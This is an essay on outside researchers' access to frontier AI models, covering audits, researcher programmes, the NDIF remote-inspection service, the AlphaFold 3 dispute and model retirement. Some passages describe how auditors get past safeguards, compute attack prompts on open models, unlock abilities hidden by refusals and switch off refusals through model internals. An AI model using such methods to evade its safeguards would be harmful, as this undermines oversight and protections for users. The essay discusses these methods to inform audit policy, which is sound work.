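Auditors have a harder task than most academics because they want to show that a model will not do something. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot show this if they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Nobody can try every input, so an auditor who gets no harmful answers may have missed the question that would produce one. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, since its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

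Auditors with white-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal calculations, can compute which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, while black-box testers mostly have to guess. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model to find abilities that its refusals hide. The same access helps them test whether a model flatters its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal signals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than many even-handed answers.

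Open models have also helped researchers test closed ones, though attackers can use the same methods. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had first computed on an open model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box access reveals how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, which shows how much outsiders can learn from a model's answers. But they would have learned much less from a failed attack than from a successful one.

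Outside testing is still close to that minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current evaluations by outsiders. Testers also get little time. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access could be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities might require access to some internal signals. They would reserve full access for cases such as a step change in ability or a release that depends on the test results.

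None of this requires a developer to publish weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without copying the model, or having them work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. A cloud-only law could meet most of their objection by requiring such access. Without that requirement, outsiders would lose the ability to do white-box testing on every model that a developer would otherwise have published.

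### What researchers can get in 2026

Company programmes mainly give researchers free use of ordinary products. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

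| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People at universities, research organisations and research nonprofits in supported countries | Up to $1,000 of API credits for 12 months | Public models only |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers in supported countries | Usually $1,000 of API credits | Public models only, no fine-tuning |
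| Anthropic AI for Science | Adults and academic teams, except in countries including China, Russia and Iran | API credits | Biosecurity review |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at selected universities | Free use of advanced features | 10,000 users at first, 100,000 planned |

These offers are useful to a chemist who wants help with data, but they don't let anyone examine a model's internals. People in the first two programmes must also follow the normal usage policy, so safety researchers who study jailbreaks risk losing their accounts. OpenAI lets banned researchers appeal. Anthropic can exempt people who already work closely with one of its employees, and it directs others to a scheme that pays for reports of jailbreaks. That exemption serves the company's critics poorly because it depends on knowing an employee. Neither company's FAQ sets conditions on publishing results.

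Anthropic's Fellows Program provides funding and a mentor, and fellows aim to produce a public paper. More than 80% of earlier fellows did so. Anthropic says fellows mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and public APIs. So even a company that keeps its own weights private relies partly on other developers' published models to train safety researchers.

Governments mostly offer computing power. In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago opened a service that gives researchers access to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI running on the laboratory's own machines (Jamison 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). OpenMined's *Two Years In* lists public computing programmes in Britain, the European Union, India and Japan. But a public supercomputer is of little use for interpretability research unless someone supplies the weights of a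 model worth studying.

### How to study a model on someone else's computer

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, lets researchers change and inspect large open models remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example in which three artificial neurons in a Llama model make it turn a statement into its opposite. The experiment works like this:

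1. On her own computer, the researcher writes a few lines of code with a program called NNsight. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set the three neurons to a high value.
2. NNsight does not run the model. It turns her instructions into a graph, which is a list of operations and the points in the model where each belongs, and sends that to NDIF.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded. It runs the prompt and carries out her operations at the right points.
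4. NDIF sends back only the values she asked to save. In this case the model continues with "lie" where it might have written "truth".

Many people can share one copy of the model because each person's changes apply only to their own experiment. A researcher can also collect gradients, which show how a small change to each number inside the model would affect the output, or train small additions to the model.

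The service helps researchers who can't run large models even when the weights are public. In a survey of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used weak models, even though much stronger open ones were available. Large models need expensive hardware and a lot of engineering. Few university groups could run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so a shared host would be more useful to many of them than downloadable weights.

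NDIF is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its publicly funded computers are for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. People elsewhere can use the software on their own hardware. Available models include Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B, and NDIF asks only that users who publish cite the project's paper and send an email.

NDIF cannot provide access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude because their owners have not given it the weights. The obstacle is mostly not technical. David Bau, who leads the project, explained in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) how a neutral host could serve closed models too. The host would limit how much data users can download, so that stealing a large model would take months and somebody would notice. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes of results a day, copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes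 of weights would take at least 140 days.

Withholding the weights doesn't fully protect them, because some results reveal more than others. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations could let a user reconstruct the weights, and they want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. A host would also have to watch for misuse, because somebody who can change a model's internals can switch off its refusals and then ask it for an exploit.

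### What happened with AlphaFold 3

Biologists have already argued over a model they could use only through a server. On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper described the method but came without the code or weights. Scientists could use a free website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial work. At launch it allowed ten predictions a day, so a group would have needed almost three years to check 10,000 combinations. It also offered only a short list of small molecules, which ruled out testing most possible drugs.

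More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature* because they could not check the results properly or build on them. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024, it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only. By then, other teams had used the published method to build similar models. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, whose code and weights companies could also use.

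DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts on questions that included biosecurity, but its stated reason for the limits was commercial. It said it wanted to help scientists without hurting Isomorphic's drug business. The restrictions fit that reason, since drug binding is what a competitor would most want to predict.

The case is good evidence that server-only access can block legitimate science, and that a developer can give weights to academics without giving them to everyone. It also shows how quickly a restriction can lose its effect once the method is public. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because predicting a molecule's shape is a long way from making a weapon, and nobody appears to have shown that the six-month wait prevented any misuse or that the later releases caused any. Frontier language models are also much harder to copy, because they cost far more to train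 and their developers publish less about their methods.

### Repeating an experiment on a model that has gone

A study of a hosted model is hard to repeat once the provider changes or retires the model. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for o3 and for GPT-5, which had come out only 16 months earlier. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises at least six for its main models. It may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. When a model is shut down, researchers also lose any versions they have fine-tuned.

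This affects some of the evidence about whether a cloud-only rule is needed. For example, participants in the laboratory trial with novices could use o3. After the shutdown, nobody can repeat the trial with the same models through the standard API. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange continued access, but that will probably be expensive. If a rule rests on tests of dangerous capabilities, providers should have to keep the tested version available to approved researchers, perhaps for five years. They can do this without offering it to the public.

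Losing a cloud service can also disable software that anyone may download. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws automatically. All seven finalists published their code. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that every released system still targeted the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. The winner, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 rented machines there. Some teams had added a local version or instructions for making one, but most systems remained practically unusable to outsiders.

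Chin and colleagues then adapted ATLANTIS to run locally and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. They could do this because they had the code, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repair a retired GPT model this way. But their version still sends requests to language models through a paid service, so its results may change when those models do.

Even with the weights, researchers may not get the same result when they repeat an experiment. Michaelov and colleagues point out that different hardware and software can change a model's output, and that the publisher may update or remove the files. They advise researchers to store a copy of the files and record exactly how they ran the model.

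### What a research exemption would have to settle

Lawmakers could exempt research from a cloud-only rule, most simply by letting universities download covered models. As with the verified downloads that *Beyond the Binary* suggests, each copy would add to the risk of a leak. Shared facilities that gave researchers remote access would need fewer copies. At the same 1% yearly risk per copy, five facilities serving 50 groups would have about a 5% chance of at least one leak in a year (1 − 0.99^5), compared with 39% if every group held the weights. A central facility would attract more thieves than a university department, but it could also afford better security.

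So an exemption should usually let researchers use the weights where they are stored. Most could work through a service like NDIF. Those who needed more access could visit a secure room, use a temporary account and leave a record of what they did. A few long training projects might justify a separate copy on an isolated machine. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) instead proposes publishing a model whose restricted abilities become available only when an authorised user arranges its parameters in a particular way. Approved groups could then run the full model themselves. But everyone else would have the locked abilities too, and if somebody found a way to unlock them, nobody could recall the published model. This seems too risky for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

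#### Who would qualify

A university address is easy to check but a poor test of whether research is worthwhile or safe. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could weigh the benefits and risks of each project, and that the most sensitive access could go to people who have earned more trust. The board should also be independent of the company's management, because otherwise the company could turn away the people most likely to embarrass it.

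Independent researchers would need another way to qualify. OpenAI's programme already excludes people without an affiliation, and a law that copied its terms would exclude them from all covered models. A board could accept an independent researcher with a checked identity, a good project and a facility willing to supervise the work. Monitored remote access might be enough for an exploit-writing model, but the board could reasonably require a visit to the facility for a dangerous biology model.

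Foreign researchers are harder to accommodate, because permission under a cloud-only law would not override export controls. A foreign doctoral student who handled controlled weights in an American laboratory could need a separate licence, and the June 2026 order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lawmakers would have to write the exemption into both sets of rules. NDIF's requirement that foreign researchers have an American collaborator is one workable model, though they would have to find a willing partner. Allied governments could instead approve one another's researchers and each host a facility. Researchers in China would probably still be excluded, as they already are from Anthropic's science programme, so American models would get fewer independent checks.

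Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive secret details of a model may not be able to publish everything they find. A developer should be able to ask for the removal of a working exploit or of numbers that would help someone rebuild the weights, but not to hold back a finding that its safeguards fail. A fixed review period, such as 60 days, with the board deciding any dispute, would give the developer time to fix the fault before publication.
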